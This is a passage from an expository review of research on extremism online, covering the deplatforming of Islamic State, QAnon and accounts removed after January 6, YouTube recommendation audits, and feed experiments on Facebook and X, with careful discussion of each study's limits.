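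*Disrupting Daesh* (Conway, Khawaja and colleagues, 2018) compared two sets of Twitter accounts collected between February and April 2017: 722 that supported Islamic State and 451 that supported other jihadist groups, such as the Taliban, which Twitter pursued much less. Twitter suspended about 65% of the Islamic State accounts before they were 70 days old, but under 20% of the others. The median Islamic State account had 14 followers, down from 177 in 2014, while the median account in the other group had about 13 times as many. A general loss of interest in Twitter among jihadists would not explain this gap, because it should have affected both groups. However, Islamic State was losing territory at the time, which may have reduced its following even without the suspensions, and the other accounts were a convenience sample.

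Propaganda still got through in bursts. Conway and colleagues found 153 accounts, nearly all pro-Islamic State, that posted links on April 3, 2017 to the group's material for that day. Only 35% of the accounts survived until midnight the next day, but by then supporters had made a similar number of new ones to share the next batch of material. An account that lasts a day can advertise a video, but it can't sustain months of conversation like those recruiters had with Alex.

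Berger also found that suspended users who came back often followed fewer accounts than before, and many stopped following mainstream ones. This may have helped recruiters, who wanted to isolate their targets. In the networks Berger monitored, the ratio of supporters to non-supporters rose by about 60% in roughly a year, though he warned that constant suspensions made the measurements hard to compare. The ratio could also have risen because curious outsiders lost interest, without anyone becoming more isolated. Conway and colleagues add that some supporters considered suspension a badge of honor and that those who persisted may have formed closer groups. But people who kept opening new accounts were probably more committed than most to begin with.

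### Telegram and the 2019 purge

In September 2015 the messaging service Telegram introduced channels, which let a user broadcast to any number of followers. Islamic State had an Arabic channel within four days. The channel had over 16,000 followers when Telegram began blocking the group's channels after the Paris attacks that November. Supporters then set up chat groups that outsiders could not find by searching.

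One Islamic State supporter thought Telegram was a poor place to preach. "No one will enter your channel except the Ansar," the supporter wrote in a post that Berger and Perez quote, using a word for people already on the group's side. The supporter wanted everyone to return to Twitter and Facebook, where the general public was. Conway and colleagues also found that Telegram exposed fewer people to the propaganda, but they noted that its Islamic State community might be more committed than Twitter's had been, and that channel and group owners had more control over who could join.

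Telegram became much harder for the Islamic State to use in November 2019, when Europol, the European Union's police agency, organized a joint action with Telegram and other companies. Eurojust's *EU judicial and law enforcement authorities join forces to disrupt terrorist propaganda* (2019) reports that Europol referred over 26,000 items to the companies and that Spanish police arrested a suspected propagandist. According to the BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine*, dozens of channels that copied the group's official news stopped posting overnight because their administrators' accounts no longer existed.

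CREST's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* summarizes a study of 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. Posting dropped sharply after the 2019 action against them and was still down when the study ended. An earlier action, in October 2018, had made only a modest difference. Supporters opened 105 new channels after the 2019 action, compared with 12 the year before, but these lasted 14 days on average instead of 302. The researchers credit sustained pressure combined with offline police work.

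Jihadists then tried smaller services such as Rocket.Chat, TamTam and Hoop Messenger. RUSI's *Mapping the Jihadist Information Ecosystem* (2019) disputes that the big platforms had solved the problem, citing jihadist content that was still widely accessible on them and supporters' use of Telegram to plan "raids" on other sites. These findings are compatible with the Twitter studies. A person could still find a video on a mainstream site, but the large, stable community that had once surrounded such videos on Twitter was gone.

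### QAnon moves from Reddit to Voat

On September 18, 2018, Reddit banned r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon forum with more than 71,000 subscribers. Many of its users moved to Voat, an unmoderated imitation of Reddit. In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023), Monti, Cinelli and colleagues compared these users with those of r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking overweight people that Reddit had banned in 2015.

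| | QAnon forum | r/fatpeoplehate |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted in the six months before the ban | 24,569 | 70,739 |
| Left Reddit and joined Voat (estimate) | 32% | 4% |
| Stayed on Reddit and did not join Voat (estimate) | 17% | 65% |
| Share of comments rated toxic, Reddit then Voat | 21%, then 30% | 29%, then 36% |
| Links between users that reappeared on Voat | 16.7% | 9.4% |

The 9.4% is no more than would be expected by chance, but the QAnon users did find some of the same people again. Those who left Reddit altogether were almost as active on Voat as they had been on Reddit. The ban seems to have disrupted QAnon's most committed followers very little.

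The exact percentages are less certain. Monti and colleagues assumed that the unusual influx of newcomers to Voat's QAnon forums came from the banned forum, but Voat was much bigger in 2018 than in 2015 and already had QAnon forums. The last two rows of the table cover only people who kept the same username, 1,341 for QAnon. The software also rated vulgar comments as toxic, so part of the increase may just be swearing on a site that allowed it.

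Reddit's ban did not stop QAnon from growing, since QAnon Facebook groups had millions of followers two years later. The other big platforms acted only in the summer of 2020. In July, Twitter removed 7,000 accounts and limited the spread of QAnon material, a step it expected to affect about 150,000 more accounts. Followers got around the new rules by using the hashtag #savethechildren, which sounded like an ordinary charity campaign, and organized about 200 rallies for August 22, according to the Mapping Militants Project.

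### After January 6

Two days after the attack on the Capitol, Twitter suspended Trump, and it removed about 70,000 other accounts around the same time. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, McCabe and colleagues studied the effects using a panel of more than 500,000 users active during the 2020 election cycle. Miller and Hendrix (2024) describe the results in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*. The share of posts linking to misinformation sites fell sharply. The removed accounts could no longer post such links, their followers had fewer to repost, and many other people who regularly spread false claims, including QAnon followers, left Twitter of their own accord.

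McCabe and colleagues say they can't reliably tell how much of the fall was due to the removals, because the riot and the news coverage of it happened at the same time. Misinformation had also declined after the 2016 election, though much sooner. The study measured links, and someone who stops reposting a false story because it no longer appears in the feed may still believe it.

People who left could move to other sites, and two studies followed them or people like them. On January 11, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right, which stayed offline until February 25. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used data from Americans who let a company track their browsing. They compared changes in the habits of 344 Parler users with changes among 652 similar people who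 used other fringe sites. Relative to the comparison group, Parler users became more likely to visit another fringe site on any given day, by 10.9 percentage points on desktop computers and 15.9 on phones. Their total use of fringe sites did not fall significantly, so even their exposure was roughly unchanged, probably because people who had already chosen Parler knew what they wanted and where else to get it.

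*The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) examines Gettr, another far-right alternative to Twitter, from July 2021 to May 2022. It compares 454 verified users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others. Both groups posted similar content, and their language became barely more toxic over time. Users with accounts on both sites were more toxic on Twitter, where they could argue with opponents.

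This is some evidence against the fear that removing people from a platform makes them steadily more extreme. It is weaker than it looks, because toxicity measures tone. A follower can call for military tribunals politely, and may have less reason to swear when everyone in the conversation agrees.

### Did anyone's views become less extreme?

*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) comes closest to showing what happened to people who stayed on Twitter. Buntain and Snegovaya surveyed users around the 2020 election, then scored the news sites that nearly 800 of them linked to on a scale from liberal to conservative. Just after the removals, the users' links became more extreme, by about the distance between the Washington Post and HuffPost. Within a few weeks the scores returned to their earlier level,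 and they kept drifting towards the center through 2021. Reddit accounts with similar habits before the removals showed no such drift.

Buntain and Snegovaya don't claim that the removals caused the result. They studied ordinary Twitter users, few of whom were likely to have been QAnon followers, and conservatives were more likely to have gone inactive and dropped out of the analysis. Because the links people share also depend on what others post, the result could mean that views softened, or that people whose views hadn't changed had fewer extreme articles to pass on.

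None of these studies counted conversions. Fewer people probably converted on Twitter once Islamic State's supporters could no longer keep an account for long, and Conway and colleagues think so too. But conversions need not fall as fast as reach. Suppose a movement's posts reach 9,900 passers-by, of whom one in 1,000 converts, and 100 people who are already curious, of whom one in ten converts. That makes about 20 converts. If a purge removes nine tenths of the passers-by from the audience but all the curious people follow the movement to its new platform, its reach falls by 89% and its converts by only 45%, to about 11.

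The polls don't suggest that the purges ended many people's belief in QAnon either. In surveys by Uscinski and colleagues, the share of Americans who said they were believers was no lower in May 2021, after both rounds of removals, than in August 2019. Some people may have stopped believing while others started, but if the belief had needed daily posts on Facebook or Twitter to survive, it should have become rarer.

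### Displacement and free expression

Horta Ribeiro, commenting on the *Nature* study for Miller and Hendrix, called its methods strong but said that misinformation might have increased on other platforms by as much as it fell on Twitter. His own Parler results make this a serious objection. The best reply is that displacement depends on how platforms carry out removals. Parler went down while its rivals stayed up, whereas the 2019 action against Islamic State involved several companies and continued long enough to shut down the replacement channels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting against several fringe sites at once, but that is much harder to justify against a political movement than against a terrorist group.

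Removals also make extremists harder to watch. Conway and colleagues note that some intelligence professionals would prefer more attention to what people post, and that further takedowns would make Twitter a less useful source.

The free-speech objection is more basic because it would stand even if removals worked perfectly. Free-speech advocates warn against letting companies police political speech, however offensive. Eurojust answers that free speech is protected because Europol only refers material to companies, and each company decides whether the material breaks its own terms. This safeguard is weak because those terms can forbid legal speech, which the police can then get removed without a court considering it. Anika Collier Navaroli, a former Twitter policy official, told Miller and Hendrix that teams like hers were mediating the world's political speech "with a few policies and a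 couple of people."

The political communication scholar Daniel Kreiss argues that the January 2021 removals were justified because platforms should protect a peaceful transfer of power when governments and parties fail to. This is a good argument for acting quickly in the days after the riot, but a much weaker one for keeping tens of thousands of people off a platform for years, especially since most QAnon believers never did anything violent.

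## Whether recommendations lead people into extreme content, 2016 to 2026

When a platform removes accounts, fewer people come across extreme material by accident. Critics think recommendation systems increase this exposure by showing such material to people who never looked for it. YouTube attracted most of this criticism. It is the most widely used social media platform in the United States, and the company says recommendations account for 70% of viewing time.

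### The rabbit-hole claim

During the 2016 presidential campaign, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies to check quotations for an article. YouTube then began recommending and autoplaying white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, Tufekci (2018) argued that this was a general pattern. Videos of Hillary Clinton led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

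In the proposed mechanism, software designed to keep people watching learns from what they click and how long they stay, then offers them more of the same. That would be enough to produce a filter bubble. A rabbit hole also requires the videos to become more extreme, perhaps because more intense ones hold people's attention longer. CJR's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018) quotes Tufekci comparing YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary, fatty food until its customers' tastes adjust and they want more of it. Her argument is partly about what people come to want, although someone can acquire a taste for shocking videos without their values changing.

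In *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, Morris (2018) called Tufekci's test unscientific but added that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions with help from a former YouTube engineer.

In June 2019, the journalist Kevin Roose illustrated the claim in The New York Times with the story of Caleb Cain, a liberal college dropout from West Virginia. Cain had said in a video, "I fell down the alt-right rabbit hole," as quoted in *West Virginia man mesmerized by extremists on YouTube*, The Press Democrat's reprint of the article. The alt-right is a loose, largely online white supremacist movement. Cain renounced it nearly five years after discovering it.

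Roose also quoted a Google researcher on a new YouTube algorithm meant to broaden users' tastes so that they would stay longer. According to the New Statesman, the researcher had told a conference, "We can really lead the users towards a different state." Such an algorithm could just as well lead someone from politics to cooking as towards extreme content, though the remark sounds sinister beside Cain's story.

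Cain's story is better evidence than the remark because it describes a person who changed. But Roose picked Cain because Cain had radicalized, much as terrorism researchers pick their cases. His story can't show how many people with similar viewing habits stayed liberal, or whether he would have found the same videos without recommendations.

Facebook faced similar accusations. Internal documents made public in 2021 suggested that changes to its algorithm had amplified angry and polarizing content, according to Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*. That would have changed what people saw, but it may or may not have changed what they thought.

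### YouTube's changes in 2019

In 2019 YouTube announced that it would reduce the spread of videos that came close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" through recommendations had fallen by 50%, and by 70% when the recommended videos came from channels they did not subscribe to. Nobody had independently checked either figure against records of what people watched, according to Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*.

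Much of the research from before and around the time of these changes seems to support the critics. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) covers 23 studies of YouTube's recommendations and "problematic" content, which ranged from extremism to videos unsafe for children. Fourteen implicated the recommendations, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate them.

That count is weaker evidence against YouTube than it appears. A study could implicate YouTube by showing that people who were already watching a conspiracy video were recommended others, which is a filter bubble but not necessarily a rabbit hole. Only four of the 23 studies accounted for personalization, although YouTube bases its recommendations partly on each user's history. One study in the review followed recommendations over time and found that YouTube came to recommend fewer conspiracy videos.

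Nobody outside YouTube can now rerun the recommendation system that Tufekci used, because that would require the old software, its training data and its users' histories. An audit of today's recommendations therefore can't show that she was wrong about those of 2016. Some records of what people watched and wrote in those years do survive.

### What viewers did

The most alarming of these records are the more than 72 million comments that Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) collected from 349 channels for *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. (Manoel Horta Ribeiro also led the later Parler study.) Besides ordinary media channels, they studied three groups. Alt-right channels promoted ideas such as a whites-only state. "Alt-lite" channels disowned white supremacy but entertained its ideas. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discussed subjects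 such as race and IQ, often without endorsing extreme views.

Ribeiro and colleagues followed people who in 2017 had commented only on videos from the two milder groups. About 12% of those they could still track in 2018, more than 60,000 people, had commented on an alt-right video that year. Among people who had commented only on media channels, the figure was about 5%. They could also trace roughly 40% of the alt-right's 2018 commenters back to a time when those people had commented only on the milder groups.

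This is evidence that people moved, but it does not show why. Someone who comments on a video may be arguing with it. The alt-right channels also became active later than the alt-lite ones, with only a little over 20% of their videos published before 2016, compared with nearly 40% for the alt-lite. A viewer who liked both from the start would have had little alt-right material to comment on in the early years, and would later have seemed to migrate from the alt-lite to the alt-right. The late start can't explain much of the movement after 2017, when there was plenty of alt-right material.

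Ribeiro and colleagues also collected over two million recommendations between May and July 2019, without personalization, and simulated users who followed them at random. After five steps through YouTube's recommended channels, about one in 25 users who started from an alt-lite channel had come across an alt-right one. The rate through recommended videos was about one in 2,000. Even that is too high for someone clicking at random, because the simulation left out the large majority of recommendations, which led to channels outside the study.

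*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used a better record of viewing, the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. This is the best available evidence about the older system because most of the data come from before or during YouTube's changes.

In an average month, only about 0.05% of users got their YouTube news mainly from far-right channels, and that share fell slightly after the end of 2016. But the far right's share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. The audience for "anti-woke" channels, which attacked progressive movements without usually endorsing the far right, grew much more.

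Far-right videos did not become more common as a viewing session went on, even in sessions of 20 videos or more, which is evidence against recommendations leading people towards the far right. Only 36% of far-right views came directly after another YouTube video, while 41% came after a page outside YouTube. The YouTube homepage also shows recommendations, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues count it among the other sources. Including its 8% would raise the share of far-right views that recommendations could explain to about 44%. The equivalent share for mainstream left-leaning videos is 51%, so far-right channels seem to have depended on recommendations somewhat less.

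The evidence against anti-woke channels being a gateway to far-right content is weaker than Hosseinmardi and colleagues suggest. From one month to the next, 2% of the anti-woke audience moved to the far-right audience, and 6% of the far-right audience moved the other way. But the anti-woke audience grew much larger than the far-right one, so similar numbers of people could have moved in each direction. For example, 2% of 3,000 people is the same number as 6% of 1,000. The study also had no data on recommendations that people ignored, and its test for change within a single session could miss a change in taste over several months.

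Chen and colleagues had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that recorded what they watched and what YouTube recommended to them between July and December 2020. Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15% watched one from an "alternative" channel, a broad category in which Joe Rogan's show accounted for more than a fifth of viewing time.

About 0.6% of participants, the equivalent of seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Subscribers to at least one of these channels accounted for 85% of the views. Non-subscribers who watched extremist videos spent an average of about two and a half seconds a week on them.

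Many participants had answered questions in 2018 about their attitudes to women and to Black Americans. In a statistical model, predicted viewing of extremist channels rose from 0.08 minutes a week at the lowest hostile sexism score to 51 minutes at the highest. The attitudes therefore came before the viewing that Chen and colleagues recorded, but not necessarily before all of the participants' viewing. Someone could have spent 2016 and 2017 following recommendations, acquired the attitudes and subscribed to the channels. By 2020 that person would look like someone who had sought the material out.

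To count rabbit holes, Chen and colleagues started with every recommendation that led someone to an alternative or extremist video, and then added conditions.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Also moved to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Also did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
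| Also did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |
| Met all these conditions and reached an extremist channel | 0.002% | 1.0% |

These events were rare, but 1% of American adults is about 2.6 million people. If YouTube had cut such viewing by 70%, and these events fell by the same proportion, they would have made up about 0.03% of visits before the cut instead of 0.01%. They would still have been rare, though perhaps not for someone like Cain, who watched for years.

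All three studies measured what people watched or commented on. None measured whether the videos changed anyone's beliefs or values.

### What the software recommends

An audit can test recommendations without waiting for people to choose them. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 sock puppets by having each watch 100 videos of one political leaning, from very left to very right. The sock puppets then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for up to 20 videos.

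There was clear evidence of a filter bubble, since the first homepage video for very right-wing accounts was also very right-wing 65.5% of the time. There was much weaker evidence of a rabbit hole, in which videos become more extreme as an account follows recommendations. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average slant of the very right-wing videos those accounts watched rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 as they followed recommendations. For very left-wing accounts, the average went from −0.75 to −0.79.

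But that scale was poorly suited to detecting radicalization. Haroon and colleagues scored each video by which politicians and other prominent partisans its sharers followed on Twitter. If *R* is the number of right-wing figures and *L* the number of left-wing ones, the score is (*R* − *L*)/(*R* + *L*). A Republican campaign speech that only Republicans shared could get the maximum score of +1, so a white supremacist's video could not score higher. The average for very right-wing accounts also had little room to rise, because it included only videos that scored at least 0.6.

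A list of channels that earlier researchers had labeled radical or conspiratorial is therefore more informative. The share of recommendations that led to these channels rose from 1.2% at the start of the trail to 2.5% at the tenth video, then fell. Yet on average 36% of the accounts were shown at least one such recommendation, ranging from 32% for left-wing and centrist accounts to 40% for very right-wing ones.

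Both results can be true. If each of 20 recommendations has a 2% chance of leading to a listed channel, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. The list was also broad, including socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon and white identity ones, so an account that was shown a listed channel was not necessarily shown an extremist one.

Sock puppet accounts watch whatever comes next, which few people do. For *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2026), Brown, Bisbee and colleagues instead recruited 1,639 real YouTube users in the fall of 2020 and had them use their own accounts. Each user started from a randomly assigned video. Some then clicked on whatever interested them, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation.

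Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than other users when they could choose, but not when they had to follow a rule, which suggests that their own choices caused the difference. In both groups, the current video strongly predicted the politics of the next recommendations, but the influence of earlier videos faded quickly. Brown and colleagues call this a "content rabbit hole," by which they mean similar content rather than more extreme content. On average, the range of recommendations narrowed and moved everyone, including Democrats, towards moderately conservative videos.

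An average could hide a few people who were led to much worse recommendations. In an earlier version of the study, published by Brookings in 2022, the researchers checked the paths of 527 users and found that 14 of them, about 3%, reached recommendations that were both unusually extreme and narrow. Each path was 20 clicks long and followed a fixed rule, so the result shows what the software offered these people, not what they would have chosen to watch.

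In *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes*, Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues (2026) mapped 154,311 recommendation links among videos on 40 topics. They found that conspiracy videos formed small networks with relatively few links, which may help explain why so few people end up watching extreme content.

### Subtracting the user from the result

Viewing records mix a user's choices with the software's suggestions, and audits leave out the user. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate choices from suggestions by comparing a real person's viewing with what the recommendations would have supplied.

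They chose 125 viewing histories, 93 of which included substantial far-right viewing, from a panel of Americans recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one always picked the top "up next" video, one picked a random video from the sidebar each time, and one picked a random video from the homepage each time.

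The researchers scored how partisan the videos were and subtracted:

*preference = partisanship of the person's own viewing − partisanship of the recommended viewing*

If the person's next 60 videos averaged 0.16 and the "up next" bot's averaged 0.06, the preference would be 0.10. A positive number means the person watched videos that were more partisan on average than the recommendations alone would have supplied, and a negative number means the videos were less partisan.

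The estimates were positive for all three rules. The starting difference was 0.029 for "up next" and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08. The difference grew with the number of far-right videos in a person's history. For the heaviest far-right viewers, following the recommendations led to much more moderate videos than the ones they had actually watched.

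The experiment with bots also measured how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who stops watching them. When bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist person had watched, far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

This is strong evidence that YouTube, at least since 2019, does not lead passive viewers to increasingly extreme videos. It is weaker evidence that recommendations have no part in extreme viewing. The real people in the panel used YouTube with recommendations on, so their viewing already included videos it had suggested. Suppose a man always clicks on the most extreme of 30 suggestions. A bot that picks at random from the same 30 will watch milder videos, and the formula will count the whole difference as his preference, even though YouTube suggested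 everything he watched. To find out what he would have watched without recommendations, researchers would need a version of YouTube that had none.

The method also takes his tastes at the 60th video as given, so if years of recommendations helped form them, it counts that influence as preference too.

### Whether recommendations changed anyone's opinions

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured opinions in four experiments with 8,883 American participants, whereas the audits and bot studies all measured exposure.

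Researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, people watched a starting video and then chose from four recommendations, up to four times. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the others the recommendations were evenly split between the two sides. People answered questions about the policy about a week before watching and again right afterward, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

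The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos less often than conservatives who received balanced ones, by 12 percentage points. Across the first three experiments, Liu and colleagues compared opinions under slanted and balanced recommendations 12 times and found a detectable difference in only two comparisons. Both concerned the minimum wage, on which people became slightly more conservative, by 0.03 and 0.05 points. The experiments could reliably detect differences as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study.

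Among moderates who were shown slanted recommendations, those who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, there was no detectable difference. Slanted recommendations might therefore preserve an effect of the first video that balanced ones remove. This is only a hint, because detecting a difference under one condition but not the other doesn't prove that the conditions had different effects.

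The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole effect directly by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions, although the political side the videos took did affect moderates' opinions.

These experiments are the best evidence on whether recommendations persuade, but they covered ordinary policy disputes. Liu and colleagues considered subjects such as white nationalism ethically too risky. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, whereas Cain's involvement lasted years. The experiments measured attitudes straight after the viewing, so they could not have detected a change in values.

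A longer experiment on YouTube itself also detected no effect on attitudes. *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and Menchen-Trevino, 2024) reports on efforts to push recommendations towards more balanced news. According to Liu and colleagues, the research followed over 2,000 frequent YouTube users over time. The users did watch more balanced news. If that doesn't moderate people's views, watching more extreme videos may not radicalize them, although the two effects need not be symmetrical. Experiments on social media feeds are also relevant and cover much longer periods.

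### How all these findings can be true

The studies seem to disagree mostly because they counted different things. Their findings are consistent if YouTube mainly recommends videos similar to those people have just watched, mixed with popular ones.

Someone who watches only music and sport would then rarely see an extremist recommendation, as Chen and colleagues found, while someone already watching an extremist channel would see many. In their data, other extremist or alternative channels made up 54% of the recommendations shown next to extremist videos and 74% of those that viewers followed. A bot that clicked at random would therefore drift towards milder videos, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots did. A bot that kept clicking would eventually reach a channel on a list of problematic ones, as many of Haroon and colleagues' did. And people would move between neighboring channels over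 the years, as Ribeiro and colleagues' commenters did, partly because the software showed those channels side by side.

On this account, recommendations do more to supply extreme content to people already interested in it than to convert people who aren't. That could still be harmful, because someone who might have lost interest in an extremist channel after a week may stay for a year if similar videos keep appearing, and by then he may have friends there. None of the studies measured how long people stayed because of recommendations.

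The account is much better supported for the years after 2019 than for earlier years. The browsing records from 2016 to 2019 are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube radicalized people on a large scale, because they show no general move towards the far right. But they include too little about what YouTube recommended to rule out that it led a minority there.

No existing experiment could find such a minority either. If slanted recommendations moved 1% of viewers by 0.3 on Liu and colleagues' scale and had no effect on the rest, the average would move by 0.003. Their experiments could not reliably detect a change in the average below 0.02. Liu and colleagues checked whether effects were larger for viewers of particular ages, education levels, political interest or YouTube use and found no such differences, but loneliness or a recent crisis might matter more than any of these. They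 doubt that researchers could recruit enough people for a much larger experiment of this kind.

Most of the evidence also comes from YouTube on desktop computers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that about 40% of people in a mobile panel visited YouTube at least once a month, compared with 20% in a desktop panel. Little of the YouTube evidence applies directly to TikTok, where people usually don't pick the next clip from a list. YouTube's viewers chose more partisan videos than the software would have given them, which is evidence against blaming the software. The software determines more of what people see on a platform that gives them less choice.

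## What experiments on social media feeds found, 2020 to 2026

Facebook, Instagram and X show users a feed of posts. A ranked feed starts with the posts that software predicts will get a reaction, and often adds posts from accounts the user does not follow. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first. Researchers can randomly assign real users to either feed and keep them there for weeks or months, far longer than the sessions in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

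### The Meta experiments of 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. In one, the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. They gave some users a chronological feed for three months and left the rest with the ranked one, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

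The change greatly altered what people saw. On Facebook, posts from untrustworthy sources, which made up 2.6% of the average feed, increased by 69%, while uncivil posts fell by 43%, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). People also spent less time on the platforms. But surveys detected no significant effect on how polarized people were over political issues, how much they disliked the other party or how much they knew about politics.

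Two related experiments on Facebook also found no effect on political attitudes. One removed reshared posts, which left people knowing less about the news. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, which supplied about half of what the median user saw.

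Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the results added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* objects that no serious critic had blamed the platforms alone. It also quotes a Politico headline that Facebook "doesn't make people more partisan." Talia Stroud, who co-led the academic team, said Clegg's comment was "not the statement we would make."

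Stroud and her co-leader, Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months might have been too short, the platforms might have been around too long for a change to matter, or people might get too much of their information elsewhere. The experiments are strong evidence that switching to a chronological feed would not have made Americans less polarized in the last weeks of a bitter campaign, but much weaker evidence that ranked feeds had not helped polarize them earlier.

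Critics also questioned the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. Guess and colleagues had reported 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, an ordinary ranked feed would have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

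That figure is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Still, the criticism seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding about attitudes less, because the chronological group saw much more untrustworthy content, yet its attitudes did not differ. However, the temporary ranking may also have been less polarizing than the usual one.

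The academics had the final say over what they published, but Meta controlled their access. Michael Wagner, who observed the project, called this "independence by permission" (quoted in Tech Policy Press). Nobody can repeat the experiments on the same platforms. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, for example, that Instagram changed its feed dramatically in 2021, two years before the results appeared.

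### Switching X's ranked feed on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran their experiment without the platform's help. They could do this because X let people choose between a ranked feed, "For you," and a chronological one, "Following." In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users, 76% of whom were already on the ranked feed and 24% on the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so roughly half of each starting group had to switch. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

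The table shows results for three political questions. The last column is the average share of people's top policy priorities that are issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

| Started on | Assigned to | People | Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Republican priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 | 19.6% | 33.4% | 37.8% |
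| Chronological | Ranked | 580 | 25.2% | 40.9% | 42.5% |
| Ranked | Ranked | 1,918 | 23.4% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Ranked | Chronological | 1,841 | 22.4% | 40.2% | 44.3% |

Switching the ranked feed on made people's opinions more conservative. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations (uncertainty range 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the policy and current-events questions, enough to move an average person to about the 55th percentile. This is an intention-to-treat effect, and about 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

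Switching the ranked feed off had no detectable effect on the same index. The group that started on the ranked feed was three times as large as the other group, so the researchers would very probably have detected a change of 0.12 in the opposite direction. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

The opinions that changed were about mainstream political disputes, so this was persuasion rather than radicalization. The change seemed to occur almost entirely among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. This may be because Democrats read the conservative posts mainly to argue with them. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study which found that X's feed favors posts that clash with users' values, especially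 for left-leaning users. The researchers suggest that the software responds to people replying to posts they dislike.

### Why the effect outlasted the feed

Gauthier and colleagues had several hundred participants install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in the ranked feed and in the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% in the chronological feed to 27.3% in the ranked one, and news organizations' share fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

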